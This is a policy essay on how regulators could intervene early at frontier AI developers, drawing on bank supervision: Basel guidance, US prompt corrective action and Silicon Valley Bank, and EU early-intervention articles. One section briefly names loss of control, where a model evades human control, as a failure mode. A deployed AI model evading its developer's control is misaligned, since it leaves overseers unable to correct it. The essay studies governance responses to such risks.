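# Early-intervention powers over frontier AI developers: what regulators could do before a crisis

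## What early intervention means, and why AI developers raise the question

Early intervention is a banking term for a supervisor's use of its powers on a firm that is deteriorating or dangerous but has not yet failed. In many countries, a supervisor who thinks a bank is weak can order it to stop growing or to dismiss an executive while the bank is still open and paying its depositors. Most governments cannot give either order to the developer of an advanced AI system, however worried they are.

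Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify them by the computing power they use in training. As of December 2026, the European Union has some legal powers over them, while nearly all the American and British powers under discussion are proposals. Bank supervisors have used early-intervention powers for decades, and have sometimes failed to use them, so banking is the natural place to learn what a working set of powers would include.

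### From supervision to resolution

Early intervention builds on everyday supervision. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an essay for the research institute GovAI, Wills defines supervision by public servants' ability to gather information from inside a firm and their discretion over what to do with it. A bank supervisor, for example, reads internal risk assessments, interviews staff at all levels, looks at new products before launch and asks for changes when something seems wrong.

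Enforcement is narrower than early intervention because it punishes a firm for breaking a rule, while early intervention can begin without a breach or even a rule that covers the problem. Bank supervisors from the major economies agree on common standards through the Basel Committee. Its *Frameworks for early supervisory intervention* (2018) describes supervisors correcting a weakness before the bank has materially breached any rule or buffer. Resolution comes last, when authorities take over a firm that has failed or is about to fail and restructure or close it in an orderly way.

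The Committee's 2018 paper sets out a bank's decline in five stages, which go roughly like this:

| Stage | What the supervisor typically does |
|---|---|
| Normal | Reviews the bank regularly and gives it a risk rating |
| Early warning | Reviews it more often, meets the board, asks in writing for a plan and a timetable |
| Oversight | Demands changes to the business plan or governance, limits growth and payouts to shareholders, raises capital requirements |
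| Mandated actions | Issues formal directions and demands a remediation plan at short notice |
| Non-viable | Hands over to the resolution regime |

The three middle rows of the table cover early intervention. Enforcement has no row because even a healthy bank can be fined for breaking a rule.

A supervisor has more options the earlier it steps in. Svoronos (2018), in *Early intervention regimes for weak banks*, distinguishes three moments. When a bank fails, all anyone can do is close it with as little disruption as possible. Once a bank has breached its minimum capital requirement, it may still be possible to save it, but this often takes new management and a new business plan, and customers may not believe in either. Before that breach, the supervisor can still ask the bank to fix its problems itself. Svoronos thinks this earliest moment has become more important over time, because customers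 and investors react faster to any sign of weakness.

### The five parts of a ladder

An intervention ladder is a set of measures, called tiers, ordered from mild to severe, each with a condition for its use. Its designer has to specify what triggers each tier, what the supervisor may then do, who makes the decision, by when, and who can overturn it. The closest thing to an international design manual is the Basel Committee's *Guidelines for identifying and dealing with weak banks* (2015), a toolkit for supervisors with no legal force of its own. The Committee carried its principles over almost word for word into *Identifying weak banks and addressing their challenges* (2026), a chapter of its consolidated guidelines.

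The trigger is the fact or finding that permits or obliges a supervisor to use a given tier. Numerical triggers are the clearest. Capital is, roughly, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses first, and if the law specifies a capital ratio, as American law does, anyone can see when a bank has fallen below it. But capital is often a backward-looking measure, as Svoronos notes. Supervisory ratings and similar judgments can reveal problems sooner, but they are less transparent and easier for a bank to challenge in court. The Basel Committee wants supervisors to be free to act before a bank crosses any threshold. It also wants them to record their reasons for not acting, just as they would for acting. This requirement is meant to discourage forbearance, which is a supervisor's failure to use a power although the condition for it is met.

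At the mild end of the Committee's list of measures, the supervisor asks the bank for an action plan. Stronger measures include operational restrictions, such as limits on expansion and bans on particular products or lines of business; management measures, such as removing directors and managers or appointing an administrator to run the bank; and shareholder measures, such as banning dividends, calling for fresh capital or suspending voting rights. A supervisor doesn't have to go through these in order. If a bank is about to run out of money, the Committee calls for immediate corrective action.

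The Committee's discussion of who decides is mostly about roles within the supervisory agency. More senior officials decide on more significant measures, and they have to give reasons. The Committee also considers outside pressure. Politicians and lobbyists may press a supervisor to wait, and agreeing in advance what happens at each tier is attractive partly because the supervisor can then point to the agreement. The Committee would combine these pre-agreed actions with some room for judgment in unusual cases. That compromise still has support at the top of the profession. Roland (2026), in *Early supervisory intervention is key to heading off bank failures*, reports that Pablo Hernández de Cos, who heads the Bank for International Settlements, concluded from the bank failures of 2023 that rules alone are unlikely to be enough.

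A deadline can apply to the bank or its supervisor. The bank needs a compliance date, which the Committee ties to the urgency and seriousness of the weakness. If the bank misses its schedule, the measures should get tougher. The supervisor may have no fixed deadline, in which case best practice is to act as quickly as possible, but supervisors can easily fail to do that.

The final question is when a court reviews a measure. Under prior court approval, a measure takes effect only once a judge has ordered or approved it, while under later court review it takes effect at once and the firm can challenge it afterwards. The Committee leans towards later review. It accepts that banks may appeal, but it does not want litigation to delay the correction, and it notes that in some countries certain orders bind the bank immediately, even while the bank contests them.

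### Why act early

The simplest reason to act early is that losses grow with delay. Citing experience from many countries, the Basel Committee says that forbearance lets a weak bank's problems grow and makes the eventual clean-up harder and more expensive. By the end, according to Svoronos, depositors are running, the bank's market value has gone and little capital is left to absorb losses. The first signs of trouble may not appear in the bank's capital and liquidity ratios. Balan, Restoy and Zamil (2025), in *Act early or pay later*, trace the failures of March 2023 to poor board oversight, bad risk management and unsustainable business models, and they point out that a bank can meet all its capital and liquidity requirements and still be close to failing.

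Supervisors can wait too long without being corrupt. They may hope in good faith that the problem will go away, and they may also fear that a forceful measure will itself start a panic. That fear has some basis, because news of an intervention can put a bank under stress that it would otherwise have avoided. The case for early action is only that delay usually does more harm.

The other reason is that the closer a firm is to failing, the less its owners have to lose and the more attractive they find risky bets, even ones that lose money on average. Suppose a bank has assets worth 100 and owes 98, leaving its owners with 2. It can make a bet that is equally likely to add 10 to its assets or destroy 20 of them. The bet loses 5 on average, so a bank that cared about everyone's money would refuse it. But the owners would hold 12 if the bet paid off and nothing if it failed, because limited liability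 spares them the shortfall of 18. The bet therefore raises the average value of their stake from 2 to 6, while the creditors, or the deposit insurer standing behind them, lose 9 on average.

Economists call this gambling for resurrection. *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019) describes it as a common view in the banking literature, but banks may not typically behave this way. *How Important is Moral Hazard for Distressed Banks?* (2020), by the same three economists, reports that distressed American banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014 on average reduced their leverage and the measures of risk that outsiders can observe. This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because an average can hide the few banks that do gamble. These banks were also regulated, and Ben-David and colleagues list regulation among the things that reduce the incentive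 to gamble, so supervision may explain part of the result. Still, the growth of losses is the better supported of the two reasons.

### Why act in steps

A regulator that intervenes early must still decide how hard to act. The classic case for escalating in steps comes from Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), a book about regulation in general. They describe an enforcement pyramid with persuasion at its wide base, where most cases end. If persuasion fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then moves up through a civil fine, criminal prosecution and temporary suspension of the firm's licence to permanent loss of the licence at the tip. Ayres and Braithwaite care more about the pyramid's shape than this particular list, which they say would not suit banking.

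Part of the case for early-intervention powers is that they help regulators respond in proportion to the offence. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine five offences of increasing seriousness and a law with only two penalties, which fit the third and fourth. Both penalties are too harsh to be acceptable for the two least serious offences, so those go unpunished. Both are too lenient for the worst offence, so a bold enough firm may find it profitable to break the law.

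Graduated penalties are also more credible. A regulator whose only sanction is drastic will rarely use it, and firms know this. One example is a broadcasting regulator that can only punish a television station by taking it off the air. Doing so is politically impossible for anything short of an outrage, so the threat deters nobody. A milder penalty that the regulator would actually impose deters more. Graduated penalties also discourage stalling. A firm can often put off the expense of complying for as long as it bargains, and stalling stops being worthwhile only if each delay brings a heavier penalty.

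Ayres and Braithwaite argue that regulators need the top of the enforcement pyramid because the more severe the last resort, the more they can achieve by persuasion at the bottom. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. A study of 96 Australian regulators found a group that had enormous powers, including the power to take over banks or halt oil rigs, but almost never used them. The study could not measure whether those regulators achieved more than the others. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, observes that gradual escalation has proved challenging in practice.

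The pyramid is also an imperfect fit for dangerous firms, because in it the regulator escalates when a firm is defiant. A bank supervisor does this too, but also escalates when a bank's condition worsens, even if the bank is cooperating. An AI developer could cooperate fully and still have a model that it cannot control. A pyramid for AI developers would therefore have to respond to danger as well as disobedience, and let the supervisor start with measures near the top.

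### What failure would mean for an AI developer

A bank fails when it cannot pay what it owes, or soon won't be able to. For an AI developer, "failure" could mean at least four things.

The first is mass harm, where a model seriously harms a great many people, either through someone's misuse or through its own actions. GovAI's *Frontier AI Regulation* gives the design of chemical weapons as an example of a capability that would make this possible. The second is loss of control, where the developer can no longer reliably stop or correct its model. The same page of the paper mentions evading human control. The third is theft of the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone who copies them and has suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's safeguards and outside the developer's control. The fourth is ordinary insolvency, which would matter to the public mainly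 because it leaves questions open, such as who ends up with the weights and who pays to keep them secure in the meantime.

Only the first of these is likely to depend on a product launch, and even it may not. A developer can lose control of a model, or have its weights stolen, during internal use, meaning the company's own use of a model before or without public release. The decline also may not be as slow as the one in the Basel table. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), the paper behind the GovAI page, warns that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. A developer might be at "normal" before a training run and near the bottom row after it.

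The biggest difference from banking, however, is who bears the losses. When a bank fails, its shareholders lose first, then the holders of its debt, then the deposit insurer. Other people suffer too if the failure spreads, which is why governments care so much. But much of the loss falls on people who had a claim on the bank, and the bank's accounts show in advance how much the owners would absorb. If a model helps someone make a chemical weapon, most of the loss falls on people who never dealt with the developer, and no balance sheet records that loss before or after it happens.

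This upsets the banking model in two ways. First, capital is no use as a trigger, except for insolvency, because a developer might be most dangerous when it is richest, having just trained its best model. Second, a developer's owners may have an incentive to gamble even when the company is financially healthy. Bank owners had that incentive when their stake had shrunk to almost nothing. But if a model could do harm many times the value of the whole company, the owners' stake is always small next to the possible loss. Reputation, liability and conscience discourage such gambles, but it is hard to know how strongly.

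Any trigger would therefore have to come from evidence inside the company, such as its test results, its security and the models it uses internally. Bank supervisors already use this sort of evidence to judge a board or a business model, but they find it the hardest to act on. Wills argues that supervisors with access could learn of a jump in capability known only to insiders, and could delay a release if the risk were serious. He concedes that many of the worst risks are still speculative, that companies may capture their supervisors because they pay far better than governments, and that the supervisors' own files would attract hackers. Governments should therefore design the powers carefully, but they also cannot count on repairing the damage afterwards. A resolution authority can sell a failed bank over a weekend and have its branches open on Monday, but it cannot recover a copied file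 of model weights.

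## Prompt corrective action for US banks, and Silicon Valley Bank

Prompt corrective action, which the US Congress enacted in 1991, is the clearest example of an intervention ladder based on numbers. A bank's capital ratios determine its tier, and supervisors must act when a bank is in the lower tiers. The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the law's first severe test. The law played no part when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023.

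### What a capital ratio measures

A bank with assets worth $100 that owes its depositors $92 has $8 of capital. Its leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total assets, is 8%.

The leverage ratio treats a government bond and a loan to a property speculator alike, so supervisors also use risk-based ratios, which count safer assets at less than their full value. If 40 of the bank's assets are US government bonds, which have a weight of zero, and the rest are business loans, which have a weight of 100%, then its risk-weighted assets are 60. Its risk-based ratio is 8 divided by 60, or about 13%. The weights mostly reflect the chance that a borrower won't repay. They largely ignore the risk that rising interest rates will reduce a safe bond's market value, and Silicon Valley Bank owned many such bonds.

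The ratios also differ in what they count as capital. Common equity Tier 1 is mainly ordinary shares and retained profits. Tier 1 adds certain preferred shares, and total capital adds weaker forms of capital such as subordinated debt, which a bank repays only after it has repaid its depositors.

### The forbearance behind the law

American savings and loan associations (thrifts) took short-term deposits and lent the money as long-term, fixed-rate mortgages. When interest rates rose around 1980, many thrifts had to pay depositors more than their mortgages earned, and the mortgages were now worth less than the thrifts owed. Regulators relaxed capital requirements and accounting rules and waited for rates to fall. Some thrifts used the extra time to take big risks in the hope of becoming solvent again, and the eventual clean-up cost taxpayers more than $100 billion.

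Supervisors of ordinary banks were lenient too. In *Bank Supervision* (1991), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half, the supervisors' efforts neither improved the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying cause. The supervisors had wide discretion over which measures to use and preferred to work informally with the banks.

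Congress responded by removing some of that discretion. The statute, 12 U.S.C. 1831o (reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Prompt corrective action*), directs supervisors to resolve banks' problems at the least possible long-term loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund. Banks pay into this fund, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) uses it to repay depositors of failed banks, generally up to $250,000 each.

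### Five categories

The thresholds below come from eCFR's *Capital measures and capital categories*, the government's online text of the regulation for national banks, as of July 2026. The same figures apply to the state-chartered banks that the Federal Reserve supervises, under eCFR's *Capital measures and capital category definitions*.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 | Common equity Tier 1 | Leverage |
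|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | |

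The first three ratios are risk-based. A bank has to pass every test in the relevant row of the table to be well or adequately capitalised, and failing any test for adequate capitalisation makes it undercapitalised. The largest banks face an additional leverage test, and qualifying small banks can use a simpler one. A bank under an order to maintain a specific level of capital cannot count as well capitalised, however high its ratios.

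### What supervisors must do and what they may do

One restriction applies to every bank: it may not pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalised. Below that line the measures accumulate.

| Category | Mandatory | Discretionary |
|---|---|---|
| Undercapitalised | The bank submits a capital restoration plan, stops growing unless the supervisor has accepted the plan and the growth fits it, and seeks approval for acquisitions, new branches and new lines of business | The supervisor may use any measure from the next tier if it is necessary |
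| Significantly undercapitalised | The supervisor takes at least one measure from a statutory list; senior executives get no bonus or pay rise without approval | The supervisor chooses from the list, which includes forced share issues, a new board election, dismissals, orders to shrink and bans on risky activities |
| Critically undercapitalised | The supervisor appoints a receiver or conservator within 90 days, or documents a better course | The supervisor may choose that other course, but only if the FDIC agrees |

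Under the FDIC rules reproduced in the Colorado Division of Banking's *Prompt Corrective Action*, a bank must normally submit the plan within 45 days of receiving notice that it is undercapitalised. The supervisor then has about 60 days to accept or reject it. If the bank submits no acceptable plan, or fails to carry one out, the supervisor treats it as significantly undercapitalised.

At that tier the supervisor must make the bank sell new shares or, if there are already grounds for a takeover, merge with another bank, unless the supervisor decides that doing so would not serve the law's purpose. A forced share issue therefore falls between mandatory and optional. It is also harsh on the existing owners, because it reduces their percentage stake in the bank.

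The management measures are discretionary. A supervisor can order the shareholders to elect a new board, or require the bank to dismiss directors and senior executives who had been in office for more than 180 days when it became undercapitalised. A dismissed executive has ten days to petition the supervisor for reinstatement and is entitled to a hearing, but must prove that keeping the job would materially strengthen the bank's ability to recover. The dismissal takes effect before any review, and the review begins at the agency that ordered the dismissal. None of the measures in the table needs a judge's approval in advance.

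In the lowest capital category, a receiver closes and winds up the bank, while a conservator runs it to preserve its value. Supervisors can make an exception to the 90-day rule, but they have to renew that decision every 90 days, and the statute eventually requires a receiver unless the bank meets strict conditions showing that it is recovering.

### A bank that loses $20 million a quarter

A hypothetical bank starts with assets of $1,000 million and capital of $110 million, and loses $20 million each quarter. For simplicity, all its capital is common equity and all its assets count in full, so every capital ratio is the same.

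| End of quarter | Assets ($m) | Capital ($m) | Ratio | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 110 | 11.0% | Well capitalised |
| 1 | 980 | 90 | 9.2% | Adequately capitalised |
| 2 | 960 | 70 | 7.3% | Undercapitalised |
| 3 | 940 | 50 | 5.3% | Significantly undercapitalised |
| 4 | 920 | 30 | 3.3% | Significantly undercapitalised |
| 5 | 900 | 10 | 1.1% | Critically undercapitalised |

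After two quarters the bank has lost more than a third of its capital, and it is only now required to submit a plan. If the bank takes its 45 days to submit the plan and the supervisor takes 60 to review it, the decision comes 105 days later, more than a quarter. By then the bank has dropped another capital tier and the plan is out of date.

At the end of the third quarter, the bank would have to sell about $27 million of new shares to be adequately capitalised again, assuming it lent out the proceeds. Investors would be buying into a bank that loses almost that much every quarter. If they refuse and the losses continue, the bank becomes critically undercapitalised at the end of the fifth quarter. By the time a receiver is appointed at the 90-day deadline, the bank's liabilities exceed its assets by about $10 million, even though everyone has met every deadline.

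By the end of the second quarter, a determined supervisor could already have replaced the executives or ordered the bank to shrink, because the statute allows, but does not require, those measures at the undercapitalised tier.

### Evidence from the financial crisis

The main evaluation of the law is GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), which covers January 2006 to September 2010. In that time 569 banks became undercapitalised or worse, and 270 of them failed. Of the other 299, 223 were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks at the end of the period, and 46 had merged or closed at little or no cost to the deposit insurance fund. Only 30, about one in twenty of the 569, were open, no longer undercapitalised and not on the problem list.

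All 270 failures cost the Deposit Insurance Fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 banks that failed without their reported capital falling to the undercapitalised level. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO found that losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower for banks that had gone through prompt corrective action, a difference that could be due to chance.

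That comparison is limited evidence against the law, because the group of 25 banks was small and its members tended to be larger than the rest. GAO also compared only failed banks, and the law may do most of its good among banks that never get so weak. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds. They also said that the 90-day rule gives potential buyers time to inspect a failing bank, which leads to higher bids. GAO measured neither benefit. Its study does show that banks rarely recover once they become undercapitalised, at least in a deep recession.

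The law did reduce forbearance. *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the inspectors general who audit the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve, reviewed a sample of 111 undercapitalised banks and the official post-mortems of 120 failed ones. It concluded that supervisors had generally taken the required measures, and that this had helped stop seriously troubled banks from adopting high-risk strategies to rebuild their capital. But about 60% of the undercapitalised banks failed anyway, and preliminary figures put the loss rates above those of the 1980s and early 1990s. FDIC officials cautioned that it was too early to compare the rates, since the estimates could change over the following years. The crisis was also unusually sudden, so the higher losses don't prove that the law made things worse.

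If a bank closes with capital at 2% of its assets and its accounts are accurate, the fund should lose very little. The typical loss was more than a quarter of assets. Even allowing for closure costs and the low prices that a failed bank's assets fetch, many of the accounts used for the triggers must have been badly out of date.

Economists had warned about this in the 1990s. GAO cites a 1995 study by Jones and King, who found that most banks at significant risk of failure in 1984–1989 would not have counted as undercapitalised under the new law. Peek and Rosengren concluded in 1996 that capital was likely to trigger intervention only after examiners knew about the problems. A bank's loans usually go bad before its capital falls, because capital doesn't fall until the bank admits that it won't get the money back.

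In the crisis, many banks also deteriorated too fast for regulators to escalate step by step. Of the 270 that failed after becoming undercapitalised, 40% went straight into one of the bottom two tiers. Nearly half of the failures came after the bank had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less.

Supervisors usually had earlier warnings. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, 82.5% had been on a supervisor's watch list within two years of failing, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Enforcement was much slower. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had no enforcement action until their last 180 days, and 28% had none until their last 90. Supervisors acted faster after June 2009, and the share with none until their last 90 days fell to about 8%.

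### How Silicon Valley Bank failed while well capitalised

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. Many of its customers kept far more in their accounts than deposit insurance covers, so they had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. According to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the managers emphasised growth without building controls to match. When deposits rose sharply while interest rates were low, the bank put much of the money into long-term bonds.

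Interest rates rose in 2022 and the bonds lost value, just as the thrifts' mortgages had four decades earlier. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. The next day customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, according to the think tank American Action Forum, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

The bank had been well capitalised by the measures in the table of thresholds. At the end of 2022 its common equity ratio was around 15%, more than double the 6.5% required for the top category. But the ratio left out losses on bonds the bank intended to keep until they matured, because accounting rules let banks carry such bonds at cost. The unrecorded loss on those bonds alone was about $15 billion, nearly as much as the total equity of the bank's parent company. Prompt corrective action therefore never began, and no supervisor had broken its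 rules.

The Federal Reserve was the bank's main federal supervisor. Its examiners' usual tool was the supervisory finding, a written demand that a bank fix a weakness. The milder form is called a "matter requiring attention". The Federal Reserve had issued 54 findings to the bank's parent group since 2019, and 31 were open at the end of 2022. In November 2021, examiners identified gaps in the group's plan for raising cash in an emergency. The group had only partly closed them when it failed some sixteen months later, according to *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's review of the failure.

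Supervisors were slower to act on interest-rate risk. Examiners saw weaknesses in how the bank managed it in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations but issued no finding, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*. They issued one in November 2022 and planned to lower the relevant rating, but the bank failed before they had completed the downgrade. The same chapter criticises a supervisory approach that was "too deliberative" and kept gathering evidence in search of consensus.

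In the review, which Michael Barr oversaw as the Fed's vice chair for supervision, the Federal Reserve (2023) blames the bank's board and managers first, then supervisors who underestimated the problems and did too little about the ones they found. It also blames the looser standards that followed a 2018 law and a shift in supervisory policy. American Action Forum disputes this last point and puts more weight on inflation and the Fed's own interest-rate rises. Those explain why the bonds lost value, but not why examiners issued no finding about the weakness for two years.

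### Late triggers and unused powers

Capital seems to have been the wrong trigger for this bank, but a defender of the existing law can reply that supervisors didn't have to wait for capital to fall. They could have sought a cease-and-desist order for unsafe or unsound practices, and in urgent cases the law lets them issue a temporary order before the main proceedings end. Section 39, a companion to prompt corrective action, also lets them demand a corrective plan from a bank with weak management or controls, and issue a public order if the bank fails to comply.

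Prompt corrective action also gives supervisors some discretion, but using it on Silicon Valley Bank would not have helped much. After notice and a chance for a hearing, a supervisor can treat a bank as if it were one category lower because it is in an unsafe condition or has not corrected a poor rating. Silicon Valley Bank was well capitalised, so it could have been treated only as "adequately capitalised", a category where the main consequence is a restriction on deposits raised through brokers and the bank does not have to write a plan.

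The reply is correct about the powers, but it isn't reassuring, because supervisors also had discretion before the crisis of 2007–2010, and the Offices of Inspector General found that they rarely used section 39. Supervisors found it hard to restrain risky banks while the risks were profitable. The Federal Reserve cites a 2011 review of 35 failed banks it had supervised, in which many examiners had spotted the main risks but had not forced the boards to act in time. After three such episodes, it is difficult to argue that supervisors just need more discretion.

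GAO proposed adding mandatory triggers that don't depend on capital, and tested several on the crisis data. In its model, a typical increase in bad loans (one standard deviation) raised a bank's chance of failing within a year from about 2.8% to 7.8%. A similar increase in the concentration of its lending raised the chance to 3.7%. For the banks that prompt corrective action had missed, the model estimated an average chance of failure of about 20% in early 2008, compared with 3% for healthy banks.

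However, an early trigger also causes false alarms. If supervisors replace the managers of every bank with a 20% chance of failing within a year, four out of five of those banks would have survived the year anyway. That error rate may be acceptable when the supervisor only demands a plan, but it is harder to defend when the supervisor takes over the bank.

The other difficulty is that people design triggers with the last crisis in mind. GAO's model counted securities as a source of safety, because a bank can sell them quickly to meet withdrawals, and it measured unstable funding by large certificates of deposit. But Silicon Valley Bank's losses came from its securities, and its customers withdrew their money from ordinary accounts. The bank could easily have looked safer than its peers on those two measures.

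A more promising trigger would use the supervisors' findings. The law could require a formal order whenever a serious finding stays open for, say, a year, unless the supervisor explains in writing why not. At Silicon Valley Bank, the gaps in the emergency funding plan would have reached that deadline in November 2022, four months before the run. No one knows whether an order then would have saved the bank. But the trigger doesn't require predicting where the next losses will come from, and it could work for an AI developer, which has no useful capital ratio. The Offices of Inspector General made a related recommendation in 2011, that the agencies consider specific criteria and matching enforcement actions for problems other than capital.

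The agencies raised the capital thresholds in 2013, but GAO reported that as of June 2015 they had added no other triggers. The regulation in force in 2026 still sorts banks by capital, except for the one-category downgrade.

### A higher bar for supervisory findings

Since then, two of the three federal agencies that supervise banks have narrowed the discretionary powers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the FDIC proposed the change in October 2025 and issued a final rule in August 2026. The rule takes effect on 2 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2026).

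The rule defines "unsafe or unsound practice", a phrase that many enforcement orders depend on but the statute does not define. Some courts had relied on a description a senior regulator gave Congress in 1966, which covered imprudent conduct that could lead to abnormal risk or loss. Under the new definition, imprudent conduct qualifies if it has already materially harmed the bank's finances, or if continuing it is likely to do so or to pose a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a summary for banks, confirms that merely possible harm is no longer enough.

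The bar for matters requiring attention is somewhat lower. Examiners may issue one for imprudent conduct that could reasonably be expected to cause such harm under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions, for conduct that has already caused it, or for an actual breach of banking law. For anything less, they can offer a "supervisory observation", which the bank may ignore. The agencies must also adjust their demands to each bank, so that less harm is needed to justify action at a larger or riskier bank.

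Supporters told the agencies that examiners had overwhelmed banks with complaints about paperwork. Opponents answered that weak policies and procedures are often the first sign of financial trouble, and that banks might now neglect their controls to improve their results. The agencies said the first objection did not match their experience, and cited the bank failures of March 2023 as a reason to concentrate on material financial risks.

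Silicon Valley Bank's failure partly supports their argument. Its interest-rate risk was clearly material, but examiners who were handling dozens of findings took years to issue one about it. The opponents, however, have better evidence on early warnings. American supervisors rate banks on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. In the 2011 evaluation, examiners' concerns about asset quality and management were the leading indicators of trouble. The OCC's list of what counts as harm to a bank's financial condition includes every rated item except management. An examiner can still object to bad management, but has to connect it to a financial loss that hasn't happened yet. That would have been hard at Silicon Valley Bank in November 2021, when interest rates were close to zero.

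The rule would not have applied directly to Silicon Valley Bank, because the Federal Reserve did not join it. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) that the Fed has instead adopted comparable standards through guidance, which it can generally change more easily than a regulation.

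## Early intervention in EU banks, and the administration of Banca Carige

American supervisors must act when a bank's capital falls below a fixed ratio. Supervisors in the European Union can intervene on broader grounds, but they mostly decide for themselves whether to do so. Their powers come from the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/59/EU* (2014), better known as the Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive. Its third title, *Early Intervention* (Articles 27 to 30), allows them to replace a bank's whole board with a temporary administrator. The European Central Bank (ECB) did this to Banca Carige, an Italian bank, on 1 January 2019. The bank's former largest shareholder was still challenging the decision in court in June 2026.

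### A trigger based on judgment

A bank meets the condition in Article 27 if it has breached the EU's prudential rules, such as its capital requirements, or is likely to breach them in the near future. A breach may be likely because the bank's finances are deteriorating rapidly, including through worsening liquidity or a rapid increase in leverage, bad loans or the concentration of its lending. Supervisors assess this with a set of indicators, which may include the bank's capital requirement (in EU law, its "own funds" requirement) plus 1.5 percentage points.

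Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of €1,000 million and must hold own funds of 10%, or €100 million. The extra margin puts the indicator at €115 million. If the bank is losing €20 million a quarter and its risk-weighted assets stay the same, it will go from the indicator to a breach in less than ten weeks, which isn't much time to find new investors.

The margin is only an example. A supervisor can act while the bank is still above it, and doesn't have to act when the bank falls below it. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that sets common standards for bank supervisors, issued guidelines in 2015 that also use supervisory ratings. Under these, a supervisor should consider early intervention if a bank's overall rating is very poor, or if it is mediocre and the rating for something like governance is very poor. In principle, this would catch a badly run bank with plenty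 of capital, such as Silicon Valley Bank.

### The measures

| Article | Condition | What the supervisor may do |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Actual or likely breach of prudential rules | Make the board carry out its recovery plan, write an action programme or change the business |
| 28 | Significant deterioration in the bank's finances, serious breaches of law or of the bank's own statutes, or serious administrative irregularities, if Article 27 measures are not enough | Remove some or all of the senior managers and directors, and approve their successors |
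| 29 | The supervisor considers new managers insufficient | Appoint one or more temporary administrators, to work alongside the board or replace it |

Article 30 deals with groups that have banks in several EU countries. Their supervisors have to consult one another, and if more than one of them wants to intervene, they try to reach a joint decision.

The first measure in Article 27 depends on a recovery plan, which a bank writes while it is healthy. The plan lists what the bank could do if its finances deteriorated significantly, such as sell a subsidiary or issue shares. It also lists the indicators that would lead the bank to consider these options. The plan cannot assume a government bailout. Once the Article 27 condition is met, the supervisor can order the bank to carry out one or more of the options. If the bank's troubles don't resemble the ones it planned for, the supervisor can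 make it update the plan and then carry out the new version by a deadline.

Ordering a bank to carry out a measure from its own plan saves time, because the bank has already worked out what it could do. The bank also can't easily object that the measure is impossible, because it proposed the measure itself. An AI developer could write a similar plan for shutting down internal use of a model or securing its weights, and a regulator could order the developer to carry it out.

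Under Article 27, the supervisor can also demand changes to the bank's strategy or legal structure, make it prepare to renegotiate its debts, and collect the information a resolution authority would need if the bank failed. It can have the board call a shareholders' meeting, or call one itself, and set the agenda, but it cannot decide how the shareholders vote.

The management measures are more drastic. Only one of the conditions in Article 28, deterioration, is financial, so a law for AI developers could adopt the other two almost unchanged. Under Article 29, the supervisor can appoint a temporary administrator and must specify the administrator's powers, which can range from advising the board to running the bank. The administrator usually has to establish the bank's true financial position and restore sound management. The appointment lasts at most a year, though the supervisor can renew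 it in exceptional cases and can dismiss the administrator at any time. Administrators must be qualified and free of conflicts of interest. The supervisor must make the appointment public unless the administrator has no power to represent the bank.

Article 29 requires only that the supervisor consider a change of managers insufficient, so the supervisor doesn't have to try one first when a bank is deteriorating quickly.

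### Why supervisors seldom used these powers

Supervisors could usually get what they wanted without these articles. A separate directive on capital requirements lets them demand more capital, restrict a bank's business and limit its dividends. They can also use these ordinary powers when a breach is only likely.

The early-intervention measures also overlap with each other. In a question the EBA published as *Removal of Senior Management*, a supervisory authority observed that Articles 27 and 28 seem to give it the same power to remove managers, on different triggers. Article 27 covers managers who are unfit for their jobs. An answer published by the EBA describes Article 28 as the stronger power and as a step before appointing a temporary administrator. In another question, *Early intervention power to remove senior management*, a different authority asked whether national law could let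 it remove managers before it had exhausted the milder measures. Supervisors who are unsure of one legal basis will naturally choose another they know better.

The other deterrent to using formal measures is publicity. A bank whose shares or bonds trade publicly generally has to disclose information that would move their price, although it can sometimes delay. It can hardly argue that investors wouldn't care about a measure that supervisors can impose only when the bank has breached its requirements or is likely to. Supervisors therefore have more reason to fear setting off a panic with a formal measure than with an ordinary supervisory letter, which attracts less attention. This objection would be weaker for AI developers because they have no depositors, though their investors and customers could still leave.

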